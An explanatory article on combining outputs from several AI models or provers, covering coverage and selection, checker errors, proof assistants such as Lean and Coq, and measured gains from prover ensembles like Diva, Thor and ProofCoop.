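# Combining the outputs of several AI models with and without a perfect checker

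## What does it mean to combine model outputs, and what does a checker do?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually produces a different output each time it runs on the same task. Developers use this variation by running one model many times, or several models, and deriving a single result from the outputs. Most research on this practice concerns tasks with a right and a wrong outcome, such as solving a mathematics problem, writing a program or proving a theorem.

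A *generator* is a model that produces outputs for a task. A *candidate* is one of those outputs, offered as a solution before anyone knows whether it is correct. A *checker* (many papers say "verifier") is a program, a person or another model that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. *Selection* is choosing the one candidate the system returns.

### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct. With k candidates per task, it is also called pass@k. If each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that succeeds on a task one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct candidate in ten tries.

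Experimenters do not know p, so they count. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 candidates for each problem. For a problem with N candidates, c of them correct, they estimated the chance of success with k tries as

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k candidates picked at random from the N are all wrong. Averaging over the problems gives pass@k.

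The user of such a system receives one output, however, and the system has to choose it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

P(correct output returned) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists).

Spending more on selection can improve a system even though it leaves less money for raising coverage. Emadi (2026) gives an example with stipulated numbers in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* The budget is 12 units, and each candidate costs one unit and is correct with probability 0.2. A cheap selection method costs 0.1 units per candidate and finds a correct candidate, when there is one, 65% of the time. A better method costs 0.8 units per candidate and finds one 95% of the time. With the cheap method, the budget covers ten candidates, so coverage is 0.893 and the system succeeds with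 probability 0.893 × 0.65 = 0.58. With the better method, it covers only six, which lowers coverage to 0.738 but raises the probability of success to 0.738 × 0.95 = 0.70.

The multiplication holds for each task, but Emadi warns that it does not generally hold for averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose both factors equal 1 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one. Each factor averages 0.6, and multiplying these averages gives 0.36. But the success rates on the two tasks are 1 and 0.04, so the true average is 0.52.

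More sampling raises coverage but does not by itself show which candidate is correct. According to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a system needs a further signal for that, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof. Brown and colleagues found that coverage far exceeded selection accuracy on MATH, a standard set of mathematics word problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 candidates to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of their selection methods, which used votes and a learned scoring model, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

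A *perfect checker* never accepts a wrong candidate and never rejects a correct one. The system can submit every candidate to the checker and return any that it accepts, so the selection factor is exactly one. Under this *union rule*, a task counts as solved if any generator solves it. Success then equals coverage, which is the upper limit for any system that only picks among its candidates. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the shortfall of every other method, the generation-verification gap, as pass@k minus the success rate. Most real systems have such a gap. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call a perfect checker that works across tasks "the rare exception rather than the rule".

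### Three models and ten problems

Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same ten problems once. In the table below, x and y stand for two different wrong answers to a problem. The union rule uses a perfect checker. The *plurality vote* has no checker. It returns the most common answer and breaks ties at random.

| Problem | Model A | Model B | Model C | Union rule returns | Plurality vote returns |
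|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | x | right | right |
| 4 | right | x | right | right | right |
| 5 | x | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | x | x | right | x |
| 7 | x | right | x | right | x |
| 8 | x | x | right | right | x |
| 9 | right | x | y | right | right, x or y, at random |
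| 10 | x | x | x | nothing | x |

Model A alone solves six problems, and B and C solve five each. The union rule solves nine. The vote solves five and has a one-in-three chance on problem 9, for an expected total of 5.33, which is fewer than model A solves alone. Coverage is 0.9 under both rules because they start from the same thirty candidates, so the difference comes entirely from selection. On average, the vote picks the correct answer on 59% of the nine problems where one exists, and its generation-verification gap is about 0.37.

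The losses come from problems 6 to 9, where only one model is right. On problems 6, 7 and 8, the other two models make the same mistake and outvote it. On problem 9 they make different mistakes, so all three answers get one vote each. On problem 10 all three models agree on a wrong answer. Voting returns that answer, whereas the union rule returns nothing, so the user learns that no model found a solution.

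Voting also requires answers that can be compared. This is easy with numerical answers, but ten proofs of the same theorem may all differ in wording and method, so none is the most common.

### Two kinds of error

Checkers outside such examples can go wrong in both directions. The *false acceptance rate* is the probability that a checker accepts a wrong candidate. The true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a correct one. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it depends on the generator as well as on the checker. If candidates are correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct ones with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, then

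precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With Emadi's illustrative values of p = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, precision is about 0.82. If the same checker receives candidates from a weaker generator, with p = 0.02, precision falls to about 0.27 because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1. A perfect checker has s = 1 and f = 0, so its precision is 1 no matter how weak the generator is.

Computer scientists describe the same two errors with the words *sound* and *complete*. A sound checker accepts only correct candidates, and a complete checker accepts every correct candidate. Test suites, the usual checkers for computer code, are not sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) illustrates this with a one-line program that only checks whether its input equals 3. The program passes a small set of tests without solving the problem.

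### How a proof assistant works

The closest thing to a perfect checker in common use is a *proof assistant*, software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). To prove something with one, a person or model starts with a *formal statement*, which is the claim written in the proof assistant's own language. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" becomes, in essence, "for all natural numbers m and n, if there is an a with m = 2a and a b with n = 2b, then there is a c with m + n = 2c."

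The next step is to write a *proof script*, a sequence of commands called tactics that replace the goal with simpler goals until none remain. For the even numbers, the script would take arbitrary m and n, unpack the two assumptions to obtain a and b, propose c = a + b, and prove the remaining equation, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), by arithmetic. *Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification* (First and Brun, 2022) describes this process in Coq. After each tactic, Coq displays the goals still open, or an error if the tactic is invalid, and the user can go back and try another. Once no goals remain, the command Qed completes the proof.

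Running the script builds a *proof term*, an expression in a much simpler core language in which every expression has a type. The theorem corresponds to one of these types, and proving it means constructing an expression of that type. The *kernel*, a small part of the assistant, does the final check that the term has that type, regardless of how plausible the proof looks. In Lean, according to *What is the kernel?*, the kernel's core operations include inferring the type of an expression, reducing expressions, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition.

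Developers keep the kernel small and separate so that users need to trust only the kernel, even if the much larger machinery around it contains mistakes. Rocq's manual calls this the de Bruijn criterion. According to Lean's manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every term that a tactic produces. The method therefore also suits unreliable generators. Barring rare kernel bugs and deliberate attempts to trick the system, an accepted proof is equally trustworthy whether it came from an expert or from a model's ten-thousandth guess.

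The kernel checks only whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean's developers distinguish from what the theorem's statement means. If someone has defined "even" wrongly, the kernel will accept a valid proof of a claim that nobody intended.

A rejection is even weaker evidence. If the script above had proposed c = ab, it would have left the equation 2a + 2b = 2ab, which is false when a and b are both 1. The assistant would have rejected the script even though the theorem is true. A rejection shows only that this proof failed, and showing that the statement is false requires a proof of its negation. First and Brun therefore give proof-search tools a precision of 100% but note that their recall, the share of theorems they prove, may be low. *Propose, Solve, Verify* similarly describes program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus as sound relative to the specification but incomplete, since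 they can reject a correct program until its author adds annotations to help the proof.

### Common checkers, ordered by how they err

Six kinds of checker recur in the research. The table starts with those whose mistakes usually come from a definite flaw in something written down, and ends with those whose mistakes come from judgement.

| Checker | How it can accept a wrong candidate | How it can reject a correct one |
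|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement does not match the intended claim | The idea is right but the formal proof has a gap |
| Answer key | Faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer, or the key is wrong | The key is wrong |
| Test suite | No test touches the fault | A test insists on one output where several are correct |
| Reward model (a model trained to score outputs) | A bad output resembles those that scored well in training | A good output looks unfamiliar |
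| Judge model (a general model asked for a verdict) | Length, position or style sways the verdict | The same |
| Person | The reader misses an error | The reader misunderstands, or applies a different standard |

Checking against an answer key tests only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the keyed answer to problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found faulty reasoning in six. They also found one problem whose key was wrong, and it was the only problem on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, never matched the key in 10,000 attempts. Emadi points out a more basic limitation, which is that there is usually no answer key outside a benchmark.

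Test suites are wrong often enough to distort results. In SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. They also found that in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Expert review helps only partly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed this screening, but a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

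Reward models and judge models learn their standard, so there is no specification to inspect and repair. A reward model typically returns a continuous score, and its errors depend on how far a candidate lies from its training data. Judge models agree well with human preferences on average, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that they systematically favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge wrote them.

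The place of people in this order is debatable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls human expert review the "gold standard". For many tasks that is fair, since readers are the highest authority on an essay's quality, and a careful mathematician is a better checker than a careless test suite. But human verdicts are hard to reproduce. Researchers generally have people grade proofs written in ordinary language from 0 to 7 with a rubric, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes such proofs as often subjective. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) orders checkers by the source of their standard: the model's own word, rules drawn from the problem text, an independent answer, or a formal system that can decide the matter. All these schemes put formal methods and learned judges far apart, but none gives a ranking of accuracy that holds for every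 task.

### Classical ensembles

Researchers were combining machine learning models, a practice called *ensemble learning*, long before language models. If several models predict tomorrow's temperature, their average is often better than a typical model's prediction because some of the errors cancel. If they sort images into categories, a vote can reduce errors in a similar way. More refined methods learn from past examples how much weight to give each model, and in *stacking* another model learns which one to rely on for a given input. The same ideas are now applied to language models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes methods that average several models' predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and methods that switch between models from one token to the next.

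All of these techniques address the same problem: nobody knows at the moment of prediction which member is right. They rely on what tends to be true, so they can discard a correct answer that only one member gave. First and Brun argue that proof search avoids this problem, and they built a prover called Diva on that argument. The proof assistant identifies the successful script afterwards, so a combined system needs no weights or estimate of which model to trust, and it proves every theorem that any of its members can prove.

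## Why can adding a model do no harm when the checker is perfect?

In most of machine learning, adding a model can make an ensemble worse, as when voting with B and C did worse than model A alone in the ten-problem example. First and Brun argue that this cannot happen to provers combined through a proof assistant, because the combination never returns a wrong proof and never loses a correct one, even if only one prover found it.

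### The proof

The argument needs only elementary set theory. Take the candidates that each generator has produced, and let S(g) be the set of tasks on which the checker accepts at least one candidate from generator g. Under the union rule, generators g₁ to gₘ together solve the set

U = S(g₁) ∪ S(g₂) ∪ … ∪ S(gₘ).

Adding a generator h changes this set to U ∪ S(h), so the system still solves every task it solved before and gains any task that only h solves. If h produces only nonsense, S(h) is empty and the set stays the same. Every returned candidate is correct because the system returns only what the checker accepts. This reasoning holds for any batch of candidates, so it also holds on average when the candidates are random.

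The proof requires only that the checker be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong candidate. If a sound checker sometimes rejects correct candidates, each S(g) may be smaller, but adding h still cannot remove a task from the union. If the checker accepts wrong candidates, the system may return one from h on a task that another generator had solved. This leads to the precision ceiling, which a later section covers.

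The proof also assumes that h's candidates are added to the existing ones, and generating them takes time and computing power. Diva, First and Brun's prover, uses 62 models, so running one full search after another would be slow. Diva instead gives each model a short turn and saves that model's unfinished proof script. If no model succeeds, each gets a longer turn and continues from where it stopped. First and Brun report that this made Diva 40 times faster.

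### Overlap determines the gain

A new model that does no harm may still do no good. Jiang, Zhou and Sharma (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Nonoverlapping Failures in LLM Prover Ensembles*, a manuscript from November 2025, describe the gain with a formula. They define a prover's risk as the probability that it fails to prove a provable statement. False proofs do not enter the risk because they assume the proof assistant accepts none. They then write

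risk of the union = average risk of the members − ambiguity effect,

where the ambiguity effect is the average, over the members, of the member's risk minus the union's risk. Suppose all ten problems in the earlier example are provable statements. The three models have risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.467. The union misses only problem 10, so its risk is 0.1 and the ambiguity effect is 0.367.

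This formula is an algebraic identity, which the manuscript calls "a simple identity". The definition of the ambiguity effect already includes the union's risk, so substituting that definition into the formula cancels the average risks and leaves the union's risk equal to itself. The formula would hold for any numbers and cannot predict how much a combination will gain. The substantive part is that the ambiguity effect is never negative, which follows from the set argument that the union fails only where every member fails.

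When provers disagree about which theorems they can prove, their union always does better than the average member, but not always better than the best one. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that any such disagreement is strictly beneficial therefore holds only in comparison with the average. If B proves half of A's theorems and no others, the two disagree often, yet their union proves exactly what A proves alone. The ambiguity effect can also rise without any gain. Adding a fourth prover that proves only problem 1 raises the average risk to 0.575 and the ambiguity effect to 0.475, while the union's risk stays at 0.1. A fourth prover that proves only problem 10 has the same individual risk, but it reduces the union's risk to zero.

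First and Brun measure diversity by how much each added model enlarges the union. Their k-th diversity value is the average number of new theorems that a k-th model adds to k − 1 others, divided by the number that at least one model proves. In the ten-problem example, one model solves 5.33 problems on average, a second adds 2.33 and a third adds 1.33. Dividing by the nine problems that at least one model solves gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The values always sum to one, and they never increase with k because later models have fewer theorems left to add.

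The models' individual success rates only loosely limit the probability that at least one of them is correct. According to *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for several samples this probability lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of all of them, capped at one. For ten samples that are each correct 10% of the time, it is 10% if they all succeed together, 65% if they are independent, and 100% if no two ever succeed together.

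Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is still not enough to determine the union rule's accuracy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studies the co-failure rate β, the share of tasks on which every model is wrong. With a perfect checker, the union rule's accuracy is exactly 1 − β. Developers more often report the average correlation between two models' errors, but the paper shows that for three or more models, no set of pairwise correlations determines β. A small example with four tasks shows why.

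| Task | Models that solve it in pool 1 | Models that solve it in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both pools, each model solves two of the four tasks, and each pair of models fails together on exactly one, so the correlation between any two models' failures is zero. But together the models solve all four tasks in pool 1 and only three in pool 2.

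This matters in practice because there are some tasks that no model solves. Chen ran 67 models on 330 questions from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and all of them failed on 17 questions, or 5.2%. This estimate is rough because there are only 17 such questions, and its 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the errors of every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen explains the excess with a simple model in which all models fail on the same share c of the tasks, and each fails independently on the rest with probability r. The rate at which all m models fail together is then c + (1 − c)rᵐ, which approaches c rather than zero as m grows. The pattern is similar for software tasks, where Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems resolves.

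Lucky guesses can hide tasks that no model can solve. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the answer options, a panel of five language models judged that every model got the same ten questions wrong. Coverage on multiple-choice tests therefore overstates what a pool of models can work out.

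A task outside the union may still be solvable in parts. Jiang and colleagues give the example of two statements, one that only A can prove and one that only B can prove. Both models may be unable to prove that the two statements are true together, in which case their union cannot prove it either. If a planning model splits the combined statement in two and sends each part to both provers, the union rule applies to the parts, and the two proofs together establish the whole. Jiang and colleagues also propose this for longer proofs, but leave the experiments to later work.

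### How coverage grows with repeated tries

The set argument also covers repeated samples from one model, since each sample can count as another generator. The size of the gain depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. If θ is the model's success rate on a task, averaging the earlier formula for independent tries over all tasks gives

coverage after n tries = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ],

where E denotes the average over tasks. As n grows, (1 − θ)ⁿ falls to zero on every task with a positive success rate, but remains at one where θ = 0. Coverage therefore approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of tasks that the model never solves.

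Putting the average success rate s into the formula for a single task gives 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which overestimates coverage whenever difficulty varies. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average rate is 50%, so the formula gives 75% coverage after two tries. The true figure is 59%, because the second try is rarely needed on the easy tasks and usually fails on the hard ones. Bay and Yearick prove the general case with Jensen's inequality, using the fact that (1 − θ)ⁿ is convex in θ for n of two or more, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average θ.

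The effect is large in real data. Using the samples that Brown and colleagues released, Iyengar finds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. After 10,000 tries it has solved most of those 44 at least once, and coverage reaches 98.44%.

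Bay and Yearick tested another possible explanation, that tries on the same problem are not independent. They compared the success rates of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same problems across five sessions. The correlation between tries on a problem, beyond what its difficulty explains, was only about 0.0007. Differences in difficulty accounted for almost all the rest.

These differences also explain the shape of the coverage curve. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage roughly follows a power of the number of samples, although the chance of failing any single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slower curve to tasks with success rates close to zero. After n tries, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate θ below about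 1/n, so the number of such tasks determines how quickly coverage rises.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Suppose that near zero, the density of success rates across tasks is about Kθ^(a−1), for positive constants K and a. When n is large, only small θ matter, and for these (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e^(−nθ). The share of tasks still unsolved is then approximately

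∫ e^(−nθ) K θ^(a−1) dθ = K Γ(a) n^(−a),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The unsolved share therefore falls as a power law with exponent a. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage implies a density of this form near zero.

For the Beta distribution, a common model of rates between zero and one, the unsolved share has an exact formula. The density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and a small value of a means many very hard tasks. The unsolved share after n tries is

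b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1),

which for large n approaches n^(−a) Γ(a + b)/Γ(b). If success rates are spread evenly between zero and one, then a = b = 1 and the product is 1/(n + 1). Ten tries then give 90.9% coverage, whereas ten tries at a uniform rate of 50% would give 99.9%.

Bay and Yearick's measurements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH correspond to a ≈ 0.29 and b ≈ 0.79. With these values, the formula gives 59% coverage after ten tries, close to the measured 61%. After 10,000 tries it gives about 94%, which is too low, so the Beta distribution is only an approximation. Still, it shows that the last tasks take many samples to solve, since halving the unsolved share takes about eleven times as many samples.

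### When a second model replaces samples from the first

With a fixed budget, samples from a second model are no longer free additions. They displace samples from the first model, and some of the displaced samples might have solved a task. Iyengar analyses this trade-off for two generators, A and B, with a perfect checker. If B receives a share λ of N samples, coverage is

1 − E[(1 − θ_A)^((1−λ)N) (1 − θ_B)^(λN)],

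where θ_A and θ_B are the two models' success rates on the same task. Differentiating at λ = 0 shows when B deserves any of the budget. Let w = (1 − θ_A)^N, the probability that A fails on a task with the whole budget. Giving B a small share raises coverage exactly when

E[w × (−log(1 − θ_B))] > E[w × (−log(1 − θ_A))].

−log(1 − θ) measures how much one more sample reduces the chance of failure. The weight w is close to zero on tasks that A almost certainly solves and close to one on tasks it almost certainly fails. So B helps only if it is better than A on the tasks that A still fails, and B's average accuracy can be a poor predictor of whether it is.

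Two cases with ten samples per task illustrate the condition. In both, A solves half the tasks with a success rate of 0.5 and never solves the rest. In the first case, B solves only the other half, at a rate of 0.3. In the second, B solves only the tasks that A can solve, at a rate of 0.1.

| Samples from A | Samples from B | Coverage if B solves the other half | Coverage if B solves only A's tasks |
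|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| 9 | 1 | 64.90% | 49.91% |
| 5 | 5 | 90.03% | 49.08% |
| 4 | 6 | 90.99% | 48.34% |
| 0 | 10 | 48.59% | 32.57% |

In the first case, B is the weaker model on average, with a mean success rate of 15% against A's 25%. Mixing still helps greatly because A's first five samples already solve 97% of the tasks A can solve, and its next five would add only three percentage points. Replacing those five with samples from B raises overall coverage from 49.95% to 90.03%, and using four samples from A and six from B does slightly better.

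In the second case, every sample given to B lowers coverage. Half the tasks have a weight of one, but neither model ever solves them, so they add nothing to either side of the condition. A is better on the remaining tasks. The even split lowers coverage by less than one percentage point because A's later samples would have added so little.

These figures assume that samples from both models cost the same. In the second case, a sample from A halves the chance of failure on a solvable task, while one from B cuts it by a tenth. It takes about 6.6 samples from B to reduce the chance of failure as much as one from A, so B would be worth using if its samples cost less than about 15% as much. Cost differences of that size do occur. Iyengar estimates that the computing cost of one MATH sample from Llama-3-70B equals that of 7.8 samples from the 8B model.

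Coverage is concave in λ, so splitting the budget evenly gives at least the average coverage of the two models used alone. Someone who does not know which model is better therefore loses nothing, on average, by splitting the budget instead of picking one model at random. If the two models have the same distribution of success rates, an even split is at least as good as either model alone, and strictly better unless their rates match on every task.

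Real models often fail on the same tasks, which limits this benefit. Across the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Iyengar represents this overlap with a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool that keeps each model's own spread of success rates and links two models through one correlation. With those spreads held fixed, a higher correlation never increases the gain from an even split, and usually reduces it. The estimated correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 on MATH and CodeContests. Mixing Llama and Gemma on MATH produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five expected if their failures had been independent.

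Formal geometry gives a similar result. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, with the number of samples fixed at four, mixing different 7-billion-parameter generators gained less than one percentage point because their failures were correlated. Some of the prover combinations in the next section gain more, but larger gains require models that fail on different tasks.

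### Sharing one budget across many tasks

So far, each task has had its own budget. If many tasks share one, a perfect checker also lets the system stop work on a task as soon as a candidate is accepted and use the rest of the budget on other tasks. Meir and colleagues compare two ways to divide the shared budget. One keeps sampling a task until it is solved and then moves to the next. The other, which they call Reset-and-Discard, tries each task once, drops those it has solved, and returns to the others in the next round.

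The first method can spend its entire budget on one very hard task. If the exponent a is below one, as it is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the average number of tries to solve a random task is infinite, and the number of solved tasks grows only as the budget raised to the power a. With an unlimited supply of new tasks, Reset-and-Discard solves tasks in proportion to the budget. In a finite pool, progress slows once mainly hard tasks remain. Meir and colleagues prove that switching tasks after every failed try is the best policy for any spread of difficulty, if nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next try is more likely to succeed on a task with fewer failures.

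## How much have combinations of provers gained from a proof assistant?

In three experiments with very different provers, pooling their proofs through a proof assistant gave proofs of about a quarter more theorems than the best prover proved alone. The pooled systems generally used more computing time, and the gain was only about 9% in a test that held the number of attempts fixed. Gains were larger when provers worked together on one proof instead of each writing its own.

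### Diva and its 62 models

First and Brun tested Diva on CoqGym, a collection of theorems from open-source Coq projects. They trained Diva's models on human-written proofs from 96 projects and tested them on 10,782 theorems from 26 others. The models are small neural networks that predict the next tactic in an unfinished proof script.

Diva uses these predictions to search for a proof. It starts from an empty script, runs a model's most likely first tactics in Coq, and extends the resulting scripts. At each level it keeps the 20 most likely tactics. It abandons a tactic if Coq reports an error or if the tactic leads to a proof state the search has already reached. The search succeeds when no goals remain and fails after ten minutes.

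All 62 models use this search, but First and Brun varied their training in nine ways. Six are training settings: the number of earlier tactics the model reads, the number of earlier tokens it reads, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), the size of its internal vectors, the number of layers, and the order of the training examples. The other three are whether the model receives each of three inputs: the current proof state, the script so far, and the partial proof term.

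Diva proved 2,338 theorems, or 21.7% of the test set. Of two earlier provers that used the same search, TacTok proved 1,388 and ASTactic proved 1,322. Diva's 62 models include theirs, so it was bound to prove at least as many theorems, and the experiment could only measure how many more the other models added.

CoqHammer, an older tool that builds proofs from a large store of known facts, proved 2,865 theorems, more than all 62 models together. But it cannot reason by induction, and Diva proved 781 theorems that CoqHammer missed. Together, the two proved 3,646 theorems, 27% more than CoqHammer alone. These included 364 that none of the three earlier tools had proved.

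The table shows how many theorems each group of models proved. The last column compares the group's total with its best member.

| What varied | Models | Average model | Best model | All together | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of input | 11 | 785 | 1,322 | 2,053 | 55% |
| Learning rate | 7 | 945 | 1,115 | 1,730 | 55% |
| Earlier tactics read | 16 | 1,064 | 1,322 | 1,858 | 41% |
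| Earlier tokens read | 16 | 1,080 | 1,322 | 1,810 | 37% |
| Size of internal vectors | 4 | 1,100 | 1,134 | 1,496 | 32% |
| Number of layers | 5 | 1,109 | 1,158 | 1,476 | 27% |
| Order of training examples | 10 | 1,073 | 1,098 | 1,232 | 12% |

First and Brun conclude that varying the kinds of input gave the most diversity. Those 11 models together proved the most theorems, 161.5% more than the average model among them. But that average is low because some models received too little information to do well, and the weakest proved only 257 theorems. When each group is compared with its own best model instead, using seven different learning rates helped just as much. The groups also differ in size, which makes the smaller ones look less useful than they might be.

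The gain from each added model fell quickly. Among the 16 models that differed in how many earlier tactics they read, a randomly chosen one proved on average 57.3% of the theorems that the group proved. A second model added 13.8 percentage points, and the remaining 14 together added 28.9, or about 2 each. Gains also shrank when groups were combined. The 11 models with different inputs proved 2,053 theorems, and the other 51 models added only 285 to the total.

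Running 62 searches of up to ten minutes each can take more than ten hours for one theorem. The turn-taking scheme described earlier avoids most of this time when Diva can find a proof. With turns of one second, the average time to find a proof fell from 685.5 seconds to 17.2. A full round of turns takes about a minute, so Diva must have found most of its proofs in the first round. A simpler scheme, in which each model gets one short turn and later the rest of its ten minutes, averaged 44.7 seconds at best. These averages cover only the theorems that Diva proved. On any other theorem, every model still runs for its full ten minutes.

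### Working on the same proof

Diva's models search separately, so Diva can't prove a theorem that needs one model's strength at one step and another's at the next. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a combination gains without this restriction. It used Isabelle, another proof assistant, and two provers with different strengths. One was a language model with 700 million parameters, and the other was Sledgehammer, Isabelle's counterpart to CoqHammer.

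Sledgehammer sends a goal, along with hundreds of possibly relevant facts from Isabelle's libraries, to automated provers outside Isabelle. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild it inside Isabelle, where the kernel checks it. The language model was poor at finding relevant facts. Only 1.9% of its steps that relied on such facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps.

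On 3,000 test theorems, the language model proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer 25.7%. Pooling their proofs gave 48.8%. Thor, the combined system, proved 57.0%.

To build Thor, Jiang and colleagues found the steps in the training proofs where Sledgehammer could finish the current goal and replaced each with a special marker. The language model learned from these edited proofs when to call Sledgehammer. When it produces the marker during a new proof, Thor runs Sledgehammer on the current goal.

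One theorem that only Thor proved states that deleting the largest element of a weight-balanced tree, a way of storing data, reduces the tree's size by one. The language model chose the right form of induction and simplified the resulting goals, and Sledgehammer found the facts needed to prove the last difficult one. Thor proved some theorems that neither prover proved alone, and these made up at least 8.2% of the test set. The figure could be higher, since Thor may have missed some theorems that one of the provers proved alone.

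The advantage was smaller on MiniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. The language model alone solved 24.2% of the 244 test problems, pooling solved 27.5%, and Thor solved 29.9%, only about six problems more than pooling.

Kaufman, First and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neural provers in *ProofCoop*. They trained five models on different Coq projects and let all five contribute to the same search. In an ordinary search, a single model suggests the next tactics at every step.

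Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a proof that (xⁿ)^m = x^(nm), which neither of two hypothetical models could complete alone. Model A is good at induction and simplification but poor at using known facts, and model B is the reverse. A starts the induction and simplifies the goals until it gets stuck. B then rewrites a goal with an assumption, A simplifies the next one, and B finishes the proof with two lemmas about powers.

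The experiment compared six ways of combining provers on 11,911 test theorems. The step counts in the table are averages per proved theorem from a random sample of 500.

| Method | What the models do | Theorems proved | Search steps per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | One model searches alone | 2,604 | 231 |
| Pooling, as in Diva | Each model searches alone | 3,287 | 306 |
| All suggestions | The search tries every model's suggested tactics | 3,937 | 709 |
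| Local searches | Every model briefly tries each new subgoal | 3,451 | 265 |
| Shared subproofs | Models reuse one another's proofs of subgoals | 3,328 | 504 |
| Stacking | A further trained model ranks the suggestions | 2,670 | 230 |
| Voting | The search prefers tactics that several models suggest | 2,633 | 184 |
| Bidding | The search prefers the most confident suggestions | 2,627 | 202 |

ProofCoop, which tries every suggestion, proved 19.8% more theorems than the pooled system. Part of this gain came from a set of standard automatic tactics that ProofCoop also tries, but ProofCoop still proved 18.3% more when the pooled system had the same tactics.

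Voting, bidding and stacking all did much worse than pooling. Coq can check whether a tactic is valid or a goal is finished, but not whether a valid tactic will eventually lead to a proof. A method that keeps only a few suggestions therefore has no perfect checker for choosing them, and weak models can make its choices worse. Removing a model can never help under the union rule, but when Kaufman and colleagues removed the two weakest models, voting improved from 2,633 theorems to 2,679 and bidding from 2,627 to 2,676.

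The size of the search limits trying everything. With five tactics per model and a depth of ten, one model can generate about 12 million proof states, and five models can generate about 100 trillion. To limit the search, ProofCoop merges similar tactics and avoids paths that have crashed Coq. As a result, it misses some theorems that the separate searches find. Pooling its proofs with those of the five separate models raised the total from 3,937 to 4,091.

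Sharing subproofs can partly offset this drawback. In the sample of 500 theorems, trying all suggestions proved 150, and adding shared subproofs raised this to 187. Kaufman and colleagues think reusing finished subproofs probably keeps the search smaller.

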